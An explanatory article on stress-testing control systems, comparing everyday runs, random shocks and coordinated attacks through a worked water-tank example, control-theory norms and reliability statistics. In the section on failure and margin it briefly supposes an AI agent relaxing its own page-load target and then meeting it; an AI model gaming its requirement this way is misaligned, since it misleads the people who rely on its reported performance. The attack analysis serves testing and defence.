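# Stress-testing control systems: normal operation, random shocks and coordinated attacks

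## What is tested, and what separates the three categories

A control system measures some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, fly-by-wire controls with the motion of an aircraft, and Internet routers with the flow of traffic. Engineers test such systems in three broad ways: they run the system in everyday conditions, break or disturb parts of it at random, or have a person or a search program try to make it fail. People tend to call a system "reliable" when it does well in any of these tests, although the tests measure different things.

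### The control loop

Cruise control in a car has all the parts of a control system. The car is the *plant*, the process being controlled. A *sensor* measures its speed, $y$. The *controller*, a small program, subtracts that reading from the *target*, $r$, the speed the driver set. It uses the difference at each moment $t$, the *error* $e(t) = r(t) - y(t)$, to compute how far to open the throttle. The throttle is the *actuator*, the part through which the controller acts on the car. Then the sensor measures again. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, call this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation the central concept in control.

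Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, names the slope of the road as the main disturbance in this loop, and *ControlAgent* (2024), a paper on designing controllers with language models, adds gusts of wind. When the road tilts up, the car slows, the error grows and the controller opens the throttle. One part of the controller adds up past error and keeps adding throttle until the error is gone, so the car briefly runs slightly too fast at the top of the hill. The same loop can handle hills, wind and a heavy load because the controller reacts only to speed and never measures the hill.

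Åström and Murray warn that feedback carries sensor noise into the system being controlled, and that a badly designed loop can oscillate or become unstable. Even a good thermostat has to switch the heater off a little before the room reaches the target temperature, because the heater and the sensor both lag.

An AI agent can act as the controller. Suppose a website's owner wants every page to load within half a second. An agent built on a language model reads the loading times through a monitoring tool, decides how many servers the site needs, and starts or stops servers through another tool. The site is the plant and the half-second is the target. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) extends the ordinary equations of a control loop to include such an agent's accumulating memory, the delayed outputs of its tools, and messages from people or other agents.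 At the highest of the paper's five levels of agency, the agent can also revise its own goal while it runs.

### Six layers

Something can go wrong at every stage of the loop. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, sorts the functions of a computer-controlled machine into five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. Computation and control both help choose an action, so a tester can treat them as one decision layer. The tester also needs a layer for the plant, which can itself change, and one for supervision, meaning the people and programs that set the target, watch the loop and step in.

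| Layer | Cruise control | AI agent running a website |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | A trailer makes the car much heavier | A software update makes every page slower to build |
| Sensing | The speed sensor reads 10 km/h too high | The monitoring tool leaves failed page loads out of its average |
| Communication | Speed readings reach the controller late | A tool call times out and the agent receives no answer |
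| Decision | A badly chosen setting makes the controller overreact | The agent acts on an outdated note in its memory |
| Actuation | The throttle sticks | The tool reports ten new servers when none has started |
| Supervision | The brake pedal fails to switch the cruise control off | The person who approves large changes approves one without reading it |

*Physical AI* (2026) points out that problems at different layers can look the same from outside but need different remedies. A car that runs 10 km/h too slow may be pulling a trailer uphill, or it may have a stuck throttle or a speed sensor that reads too high. Feedback corrects for the trailer as long as the engine has power to spare. It doesn't correct for the sensor, because the controller receives a reading exactly on target and holds the car at the wrong speed. Testers therefore have to specify both the layer at which they introduce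 a problem and the size of the problem.

### Failure and margin

A *failure* is a violation of a requirement that the testers wrote down before the test. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) likewise uses the word for any violation of the specification. In one of its examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time.

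Suppose that the requirement for cruise control is that the car, once it has reached the target speed, stays within 5 km/h of it. The *margin* of a run is then

$$m = 5 - \max_t |r(t) - v(t)|,$$

where $v$ is the true speed. In words: find the moment when the car was furthest from its target, and subtract that distance from the 5 km/h allowed. If the worst error was 3 km/h, the margin is 2. If it was 6, the margin is −1 and the run has failed. The formula uses the true speed and leaves the sensor's reading out, since otherwise a faulty sensor could hide a failure. A margin carries more information than a pass or a fail. A run that passes by 0.1 km/h gives testers a good idea of where to look next.

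*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists two ways for a service to fail: it departs from its specification, or the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. Only the first gives a negative margin, so the definition misses the second. An AI agent with authority over its own goal could also relax the half-second target to two seconds and then meet it perfectly, so testers have to score it against the original written requirement.

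### Who chooses the disturbance

A *disturbance* is anything that pushes the system away from its intended behaviour, whatever the cause. Control textbooks often reserve the word for outside forces on the plant, but here it also covers corrupted readings and lost messages. A *shock* is a disturbance drawn at random from a stated distribution, which specifies what can happen and how likely each possibility is. An *attack* is a disturbance that a person or search procedure chooses in order to make the system fail.

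The three categories of test differ in their disturbances. In a *stable scenario*, the disturbances are those that occur in the everyday environment. A *perturbed scenario* adds shocks at one or more layers. In an *adversarial scenario*, an opponent chooses the disturbances within limits that the testers set.

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, call the behaviour of a networked control system nominal when no fault acts on the plant and every reading and command arrives as sent. Even then, the system faces noise and mismatch between the model and the real process. Designers partly decide where everyday conditions end and shocks begin. A strong crosswind is routine for a car on a coast road but rare in a sheltered valley, so designers have to settle which case applies when they state the conditions of use.

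The line between shocks and attacks is sharper, even though both can act at the same point in the control loop and have the same immediate effect. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty simulated tasks for controllers that learn by trial and error, with modules that corrupt what the controller observes, what it does or its surroundings. Each module can run at random, for instance by adding noise drawn from a bell curve to a reading. An opponent can also control the module, picking a false reading from a permitted range around the true one. In one version, the opponent is a large language model given a description of the task, the current state and the controller's reward.

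Teixeira and colleagues put the same thing into equations. Their model of the plant has a term $f_k$ for whatever anomaly strikes the physical process at time step $k$, a term that engineers have long used for broken parts. When they turn to physical attacks they keep the equation and reuse the term. What they add is a rule for choosing its value:

$$a_k = g(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{I}_k).$$

The attack $a_k$ at step $k$ depends on $\mathcal{K}$, the attacker's prior knowledge of the system, and $\mathcal{I}_k$, the data the attacker has gathered so far. The probability of a random shock may depend on the state of the system, as when a hot motor breaks more often than a cold one, but no one times the shock to do the most damage. A tester who draws 10,000 random shocks and reports only the worst has run a crude search for the most damaging one, so the result belongs with the attacks.

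Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a bank fraud that shows how much the choice of test can matter. A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the central computers were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. The scheme worked in ordinary use, and a worn or scratched strip would hardly ever have turned one valid account number into another. Then a man with access to a card-encoding machine wrote someone else's account number onto his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew that person's money. Anderson and Needham compare working against such opponents to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

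The same physical event can occur in all three categories. In a fleet of old vans whose speed sensors fail every month, a sensor failure is part of normal operation, and the requirement should cover it. In a random-shock test, a generator can disable the sensor at a random moment. An attacker can wait for a steep descent, then disable the sensor and suppress the warning light. The categories differ in what determines when the sensor fails and what else happens with it. A *coordinated attack* acts on several points or layers, with the parts timed to help one another. Teixeira and colleagues cite an irrigation system where attackers pumped water out while corrupting the measurements of the water level.

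After a disturbance, an operator may not be able to tell a fault from an attack. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, proposes checking which other devices are affected. If the motorised valve at the inlet of a tank fails, the flow sensor's reading changes too, but a failed flow sensor doesn't affect the valve. A faulty sensor can therefore be wrong alone, while an attacker on the sensor, the paper argues, has to tamper with the valve as well. That holds only if the attacker wants the two devices to agree. An attacker who wants the damage to look like wear can leave the valve alone, and *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) notes that attackers can imitate faults or string several of them together. Operators who guess wrong may then apply the wrong remedy. Testers know how each disturbance came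 about, but they lose that advantage if they log only the event ("sensor dead at 14:02") and not how it was chosen.

### Three quantities

Each category concerns a different number. Here $x$ denotes all the disturbances over a whole run, and $m(x)$ denotes that run's margin.

For stable scenarios the number is the expected performance,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}[J(x)].$$

$J(x)$ is a score for the run, such as the average speed error. The symbol $p_0$ is the *operational profile*, the distribution of conditions the system meets in use, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. This average measures how well the system does on a typical day.

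For perturbed scenarios it is the probability of failure,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \Pr_{x \sim p}[m(x) < 0],$$

which is the chance that a run ends with a negative margin when the shocks come from the stated distribution $p$. Corso and colleagues write it as the average of a quantity that equals 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not. If 3 runs out of 1,000 fail, the estimate is 0.003.

For adversarial scenarios it is the worst outcome,

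$$\min_{x \in X} m(x),$$

the lowest margin that any disturbance in the set $X$ can produce. The set contains everything that the opponent may do, and its limits on size, duration, number of points and number of attempts are the *attack budget*. No probabilities appear in this formula. A search can settle the matter in one direction only: a single failing run proves that the minimum is negative, but a search that comes back empty-handed may have missed something.

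Suppose, as an invented example, that a car's speed sensor freezes at the target speed for one minute on one trip in 1,000, and that each trip lasts sixty minutes. A freeze is harmless on flat road, because the throttle stays where it was. It causes a failure during the one minute when the car is going down a steep hill, because the car gathers speed and the controller can't detect it. If the freeze is equally likely to happen in any minute, the probability of failure is $1/1000 \times 1/60$, or one failure in 60,000 trips. An opponent who can cause one freeze picks the steep minute and succeeds every time. Neither failure rate can be worked out from the average performance on trips without a freeze.

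The two numbers also change for different reasons. If freezes become twice as common, the probability of failure doubles to 1 in 30,000 and the worst outcome stays the same. If the testers add one new trick to the opponent's set, the worst outcome may drop sharply, even when the trick is so unlikely to occur by chance that the probability of failure hardly changes. Readers therefore need to know the distribution used to calculate the probability and the set of tricks used to find the worst outcome.

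### "Stable" and "reliable"

"Stable scenario" describes the test conditions, while stability in control theory is a property of the system. Åström and Murray define it as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. A badly tuned cruise control can swing ever more wildly on a flat, windless road, which makes it an unstable system in a stable scenario. Another can let the speed wander by up to 20 km/h and no further, which makes it stable even though it fails a requirement of 5 km/h. The Wright brothers' aircraft was itself unstable and flew only because the pilot constantly corrected it, so every ordinary flight was a stable scenario with an unstable aircraft.

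"Reliable" causes more trouble because it covers several claims. In everyday speech it often means that something works day after day. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, uses it for a program that keeps working through random errors and mistakes, and treats withstanding an intelligent adversary as a separate matter. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, whatever might interrupt it. They also ask that a specification state how frequent and severe failures may be, for which classes of faults and in which environment of use. Test results should be stated with the same care. A buyer told only that "the cruise control is reliable" can't tell whether its average error in ordinary driving was 1 km/h, whether it left the 5 km/h band in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs with randomly timed sensor faults, or whether a week of searching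 found no single sensor fault of up to one minute that pushed it outside that band.

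## One small control loop tested in all three ways

Consider a water tank whose level a controller has to hold at a set height. The tank is an invented example, and every number given for it follows from its equations by arithmetic. Let $x(k)$ be the error in the level after $k$ minutes, in centimetres, positive when the water is too high. Once a minute the controller reads the level sensor and moves the level by $u(k)$, enough to remove a tenth of the error it reads. Meanwhile rain, leaks and people opening taps move the level by $w(k)$, the disturbance:

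$$x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), \qquad u(k) = -0.1 \times \text{reading}.$$

When the sensor is accurate, the reading equals $x(k)$ and the two equations collapse into one:

$$x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + w(k).$$

Each minute, nine-tenths of the error remains and the new disturbance is added to it. The error starts at $x(0) = 0$. The tank fails if the error ever exceeds 9.5 cm in either direction, so a run's margin is 9.5 cm minus its largest absolute error.

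### Three tests of the same tank

Suppose $w$ stays within 0.1 cm a minute in normal operation. If the error is at most 1 cm now, then a minute later it is at most $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$ cm. An error that starts within 1 cm therefore never exceeds 1 cm, and the margin never drops below 8.5. More testing gives a better estimate of the average error (*Tests under normal operation* covers how much is needed), but it would never produce a failure.

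An engineer can still work out the factor 0.9 from how small errors die out in the everyday readings, and use it to predict the effect of larger disturbances. But someone has to think of making that prediction, and it assumes that the tank behaves the same way when the valve has to work ten times as hard.

For the perturbed scenario, let a coin toss decide each minute whether $w$ is +1 or −1. Older shocks count for less, because the controller has had time to work on them:

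$$x(k) = w(k-1) + 0.9\,w(k-2) + 0.81\,w(k-3) + \dots$$

The variance of the error is the sum of the squared weights, $1/(1 - 0.81) = 5.26$, so the standard deviation is 2.29 cm. The 9.5 cm limit is a little over four standard deviations from the mean.

On the high side, the error would be close to 10 cm if every shock so far had been +1, and it could never exceed 10 cm. A failure requires an error within 0.5 cm of that limit. Changing one shock from +1 to −1 lowers the error by twice that shock's weight. The fourteenth most recent shock has weight $0.9^{13} = 0.254$, so changing it lowers the error by 0.508 cm, which is enough to prevent a failure, and more recent shocks have larger weights. A failure on the high side therefore requires at least the last 14 shocks to be +1, which has a probability of 1 in 16,384.

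Even that isn't enough, because 14 such shocks contribute only 7.71 cm. The earlier ones have to supply more than 1.79 cm, which is 3.406 times their own standard deviation of 0.525. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this can happen. In the form that *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024), a paper on private data analysis, gives for weighted sums of random signs, the chance of reaching $t$ standard deviations is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. The earlier tosses are independent of the last 14, so the two chances multiply, and a factor of 2 covers failures on the low side:

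$$2 \times \frac{1}{16{,}384} \times e^{-3.406^2/2} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-7}.$$

So the chance of being outside the limit in any minute is below 4 in 10 million. Over 10,000 minutes, about a week, the chance of seeing any failure is below 0.4 percent. A tester would have to run the tank for more than two and a half years to have even odds of seeing one.

A tester who skipped this calculation and fitted a bell curve to the errors would estimate the chance of exceeding the limit at about 35 in a million per minute, at least ninety times too high. The bell curve overestimates this chance because it has no upper bound, while the tank's error can't exceed 10, which is close to the limit.

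For the adversarial scenario, let an opponent choose $w$ each minute from the same two values. The opponent picks +1 every time. The error is then

$$x(k) = 10\,(1 - 0.9^k),$$

which is 9.48 at step 28 and 9.53 at step 29. The tank fails in under half an hour. Each push is exactly as strong as a random shock, and only the order of the signs has changed. Coin tosses can fail the tank by step 29 only if all 29 agree, one chance in about 268 million.

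The figure of 4 in 10 million depends heavily on the coin being fair and each toss being independent of the last. Rain is not independent from minute to minute, since a wet minute usually follows another wet minute. Suppose that each shock repeats the sign of the one before it 19 times in 20. The shocks are as large as before and still average zero, but the standard deviation of the error rises from 2.29 to 7.1 cm. About one run of equal signs in six now lasts 36 minutes or more, long enough to cause a failure from any level the tank can have reached. With this more realistic weather, a week of random testing would find the weakness many times. A report that describes the test only as "random shocks of 1 cm" therefore omits the most important assumption, which is how each shock depends on the one before it.

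### From the tank to other linear loops

The tank is *linear*: doubling every disturbance doubles every error. A linear loop that starts at rest has an *impulse response*, the list of errors that follow a single push of size 1. Writing $h(j)$ for the error left $j$ steps after the push first shows, the tank has $h = 1, 0.9, 0.81, \dots$ Any error is a sum of past disturbances, each multiplied by the matching entry of $h$. Two numbers then describe the loop:

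$$\text{average gain} = \sqrt{\sum_j h(j)^2}, \qquad \text{worst-case gain} = \sum_j |h(j)|.$$

The average gain is the long-run standard deviation of the error under independent random shocks of size 1. The worst-case gain is the ceiling on the error under any sequence of pushes no larger than 1. *Sums, rearrangements, and norms* (2010) proves both results for finite weighted sums of random signs. The largest value of such a sum is the sum of the absolute weights, which an opponent can reach by choosing each sign to match the sign of its weight.

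Montgomery-Smith's *The Distribution of Non-Commutative Rademacher Series* gives a formula for how often random signs reach values between these two extremes. Up to constants, the formula adds the largest weights to a multiple of the square root of the sum of the squares of the rest. The tank calculation has the same two parts: 14 recent shocks that all add to the error, and other shocks that happen to add moderately to it. Very large errors under random shocks come from short stretches in which the shocks happen to match what an opponent would have chosen.

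For a loop that keeps a fraction $a$ of its error at each step, the worst-case gain is $1/(1-a)$ and the average gain is $1/\sqrt{1-a^2}$. Their ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+a}{1-a}}.$$

| Fraction of error kept per step | Average gain | Worst-case gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 100 | 14.1 |

The ratio grows when the effects of past pushes last longer. If a controller removes half the error every minute, a push from ten minutes ago has almost no effect, so an opponent gains little by combining pushes. If it removes 1 percent, hundreds of past pushes still affect the tank, and an opponent can choose them so that they add up, whereas random ones largely cancel. A good result with random shocks is therefore weaker evidence that the loop can withstand an opponent when the loop is slow. A faster controller, though, lets sensor noise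 disturb the tank more.

The steady push works because the controller reacts only to the current error. A designer could make the controller also respond to accumulated past error, as cruise control does. Each minute, it would subtract a further 0.0025 times the running total of all earlier readings. With this change, under the steady push of +1 that broke the first controller, the error climbs to about 7.5 cm in twenty minutes and then fades to zero.

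The worst-case gain, however, has risen from 10 to 15.1. Suppose the opponent pushes down for a long time. The running total grows until the controller adds 1 cm a minute to cancel the push, and the level returns to its target. When the opponent then starts to push up, the controller is still adding water, so for a while its correction and the push both raise the level, and the error approaches twice 7.5. Twenty minutes of −1 followed by nineteen of +1 are enough to break the 9.5 cm limit, bringing the error to 9.54 at step 39. A tester who tried only the steady push would have wrongly called the new controller safe against disturbances of 1 cm.

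### Two traditions in control theory

Control theorists have design methods for both average and worst-case performance. *System Level Synthesis* (Anderson, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a loop of the tank's form, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $A$ and $B$ describe the plant, and changes only the assumptions about $w$. If $w$ is random and follows a bell curve, the designer minimises the expected value of a cost that adds up squared errors and squared control effort. If $w$ can be anything with limited total energy (the sum of its squares), the designer minimises the cost under the worst such $w$. If $w$ can be anything with limited size at each moment, the designer minimises the largest value that the errors and control actions can reach. Each assumption leads to a different optimisation problem, and so generally to a different controller for the same plant.

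The first of these belongs to the stochastic tradition. Its best-known method is *LQG* (linear quadratic Gaussian), which assumes a linear plant, a cost made of squared terms, and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The matching measure is the *$H_2$ norm*. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the expected root-mean-square output when the disturbance is white noise (noise with no memory). For the tank's level, it is the average gain, 2.29. The norm depends only on the size of the shocks and their lack of memory, so coin tosses and bell-curve noise of the same variance give the same value.

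Worst-case control has more than one branch because the worst case depends on how the opponent's disturbances are limited. *$H_\infty$ control* limits their energy. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023) studies it alongside LQG, replacing random noise with adversarial disturbances of energy at most 1. The $H_\infty$ norm is the largest possible ratio of output to disturbance, each measured by the square root of its energy. The $\ell_1$ branch instead limits the size of each push, and its norm is the worst-case gain, $\sum|h(j)|$. In *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, Vidyasagar (1986) posed this branch's design problem, which is to find a controller that minimizes the largest plant output when the disturbance comes from passing an arbitrary input of unit amplitude through a stable system.

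The two tank controllers compare as follows:

| Measure | Reacts to current error only | Also adds up past error |
|---|---|---|
| $H_2$: average gain under random shocks | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| $H_\infty$: largest energy gain (square root) | 10 | 10.3 |
| $\ell_1$: worst-case gain for pushes of limited size | 10 | 15.1 |
| Largest error under a steady push of 1 | 10 | 7.5 |

An engineer who looked only at the first two rows would see almost no difference between the controllers. *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987) shows that a system can respond weakly at every frequency and still greatly amplify the peaks of a signal. It also shows that if a system's state consists of $n$ numbers, its worst-case gain is at most $2n+1$ times the $H_\infty$ norm. With the second controller, the state consists of two numbers, the level error and the running total, so the bound is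 about 51, well above the true gain of 15.1. An engineer can get a more precise figure by calculating the gain directly. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (1992) bounds the part of the impulse response left over after any number of terms, so the gain can be computed to any desired accuracy.

The best attack also depends on how the opponent is limited. If the opponent of the first controller can make pushes of any size but must keep their total energy low, the lowest-energy attack starts gently and makes its strongest push, 1.8 cm, in the last minute. It passes 9.5 cm with an energy of just over 17, while the steady push needs 29. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) covers several such limits in one framework, with conditions that bound the $H_\infty$ norm, the largest peak from a disturbance of limited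 energy, and the largest peak from a disturbance of limited size.

Designers can also combine both traditions. Ramasubramanian and colleagues treat a cap on the $H_\infty$ norm as the safety requirement, then minimise an upper bound on the $H_2$ cost among controllers that meet it. They tested the method on a model of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in process control, under arbitrary adversarial inputs and under a denial-of-service attack. The cap has to be a separate requirement because a low average cost doesn't guarantee that the $H_\infty$ norm stays below it. An LQG controller can be optimal for the assumed noise and still go unstable when the actuator is slightly stronger or weaker than modelled.

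All these gains come from a model, and if the loop is linear and the model is correct, they can replace a search for the worst disturbance. But the loop is no longer linear once a valve reaches its stop, and a neural network or language model controller generally has no single impulse response to add up. Testers of such systems have to look for the worst case by trial.

### A steady push and a stuck sensor

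So far the opponent has acted only on the plant. With the first controller, the worst-case gain is 10, so if the limit is raised from 9.5 to 12 cm, no sequence of pushes within 1 cm can any longer make the tank fail while the sensor works. The sum of the impulse response proves this without a search.

Now let the opponent reach the sensing layer and fix the reading at zero. From rest and with no disturbance, nothing happens. The level is on target, the reading is correct by coincidence, and the controller rightly does nothing. (Starting from rest matters here. If the sensor sticks when the error is 5 cm, the error stays at 5 cm.)

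Together the two have a very different effect. The controller reads zero and never acts, so

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + 1.$$

The error grows by 1 cm a minute, reaches 12 cm at step 12 and passes the limit at step 13. Throughout, the reading stays exactly at the target level, so an alarm based only on the reading does not go off (detectors that compare readings with a model are covered under *Coordinated attacks*). The controller that adds up past error does no better, because the measured error is zero at every step and so is its sum.

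This is a minimal coordinated attack. The push moves the level, and the stuck sensor prevents the correction that would have contained the change. A tester who checked each layer separately would have passed the tank both times, because the plant layer had a proof and the sensing test produced a flat line.

Random testing could also have found the weakness. With the sensor stuck, the fraction of error that the loop keeps per step rises from 0.9 to 1, so old shocks no longer fade, and the average gain and the worst-case gain both grow without limit. Under coin-toss shocks the error becomes a *random walk*, which tends to wander further from its starting point over time. It takes 169 minutes on average to pass 12 cm in either direction, and a random test of 1,000 minutes would show the failure more than 99.9 percent of the time. The shocks must hit the plant while the sensor is stuck, and a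 plan that injects only one kind of fault per run never creates that situation, however many runs it includes.

The opponent's advantage returns when the fault is short. If the loop starts from rest and the sensor sticks for only thirty minutes, random shocks carry the level past 12 cm in about 3 percent of runs, while the steady push does so every time, seventeen minutes before the fault ends.

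## Tests under normal operation

For the water tank, a short calculation proved that everyday disturbances could never cause a failure. Most control systems are too complicated for such a proof, so testers run them in everyday conditions and record what happens.

### Building the tests

The tester begins with the operational profile, and logs are usually the best source for it. For the AI agent that keeps a website's pages loading within half a second, the tester could sort a year of traffic logs into ordinary days, weekends and sale days, count each kind, and draw test days at random in the same proportions. A new site has no logs, so the tester has to work from forecasts or from a similar site. Logs can also be misleading. If staff used to add servers by hand before every sale, the logs contain no sale that started with too few servers.

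Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that tests predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. They add that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

The tester also has to decide which conditions count as normal. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call conditions nominal when the car has no defects, everyone else on the road obeys the rules and there are no temporary construction sites. That definition is clear, but few real cities meet it. A profile drawn from logs would include roadworks and drivers who break the rules as often as they occur.

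Each run has to last long enough for slow effects to appear. In the tank, a push loses 99 percent of its effect within 44 minutes, so a one-hour run would be long enough if nothing else changed. But sensors drift over months, and an AI agent accumulates notes in its memory. A thousand one-hour runs that each start with an empty memory provide no evidence about the agent's sixth week. A tester who can't wait that long can start some of the runs from a saved memory of the right age.

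Simulators generate their random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*. A new seed gives a new run from the same profile, and saving the seeds usually lets a tester repeat a run that went wrong. With learned controllers, testers also need to train and test several agents, because training is random too. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested five separate agents on a simulated driving task. The median agent hit a wall about once in 1,000 episodes, the worst once in 200 and the best once in 2,700. A failure rate measured on one trained agent may therefore be badly wrong for another.

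Tests also need varied starting positions. A car that can complete a manoeuvre from one position should be able to complete it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues found that most of the eight open-source autopilots they tested lacked this property, so a pass from one position was weak evidence that the autopilot would pass from nearby ones.

Testers should fix the pass criteria before the first run, because afterwards they can always find a threshold that the system meets. The criteria also have to be demanding enough that a faulty system would fail. Li and colleagues describe a car approaching a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through. The car passes, but the result doesn't show whether it would have stopped at a red light.

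### What everyday runs reveal

If the average error over a long run isn't zero, the system has a steady error. A trend in the error indicates drift, and a pattern that repeats at regular intervals suggests oscillation. None of these necessarily causes a failure. With the first tank controller, a constant leak of 0.05 cm a minute keeps the level 0.5 cm low, well within the 9.5 cm limit, so a tester who records only passes and failures will miss the error.

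Everyday runs are also the natural place to count false alarms. If an alarm program checks the tank once a minute and goes off wrongly in only one check out of 1,000, the operator would still get about ten false alarms a week.

Unnecessary interventions by safety mechanisms are harder to count. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that can allow or override a self-driving car's plan. When the monitor allows the plan, later recordings usually show whether it was right. When it brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. The tester has to use a model to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on the model chosen.

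Tests under normal operation also provide the baseline for tests with random shocks and coordinated attacks. If the website misses its target in 2 percent of ordinary hours and in 3 percent of hours with injected faults, the faults account for one percentage point. Testers can make the comparison more precise by running each random seed twice, with and without the fault, so that the same visitors arrive in both runs.

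### What a clean record supports

Often the result is that nothing failed. Suppose that the system fails in each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$, which is tiny if $p$ is large. The usual convention is to rule out every $p$ that would have given a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left is the 95 percent upper bound:

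$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3 percent. Solving for $n$ gives $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, so a tester needs 29,956 clean runs to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The bound means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing, which is different from a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies below the bound.

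Good systems often fail this test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate, the system has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 29,956 runs. To have a 95 percent chance of no failures, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 584,000. A tester who planned from the start to accept one failure would need about 47,400 runs. A tester who repeats the test until it comes out clean and discards the earlier attempts no longer has a 95 percent bound.

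After fixing a bug, the tester has to restart the test count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. For an AI agent, changing the language model or editing the prompt creates a new version.

The formula also depends on the runs being independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence by giving a separate probability, here $\lambda$, to a failure that comes straight after another failure. In a model of this kind the chance of a clean record is roughly $e^{-np(1-\lambda)}$, and the bound becomes

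$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-\lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, failures come in bursts of ten on average. Bursts are one-tenth as common as individual failures, so the tester needs about 300,000 clean runs instead of the previous 30,000.

### Very low failure rates

Some learned controllers already fail too rarely for plain testing to be practical. On another task, Uesato and colleagues tested agents that had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the 300,000 used for training. *Importance sampling*, which tests difficult cases more often and then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this, can reduce that number (see *Searching for rare failures and estimating how likely they are*).

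Aircraft requirements are far stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing a single unit would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that costs would rarely allow testing more than ten units.

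*Reliability growth models* extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time are a partial exception. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 1.3 years for a system that handles one input a day, but still 1,900 years for one that handles one input a minute, as the tank controller does.

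Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, such an observer should give the system a chance of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of running for another $t$ hours. If $t = t_0$, the chance is one half. So an observer who wants even odds of another billion failure-free hours must first have seen a billion. The requirement itself isn't absurd. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in thirty years.

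In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their earlier message was still valid, although readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests affordable. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that judges each run can be trusted.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 American traffic death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as a benchmark for self-driving cars. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

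The robotaxi company Waymo has nearly reached the smaller figure. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives its total as 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car struck them. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair count should include this one. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. According to Clubic, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

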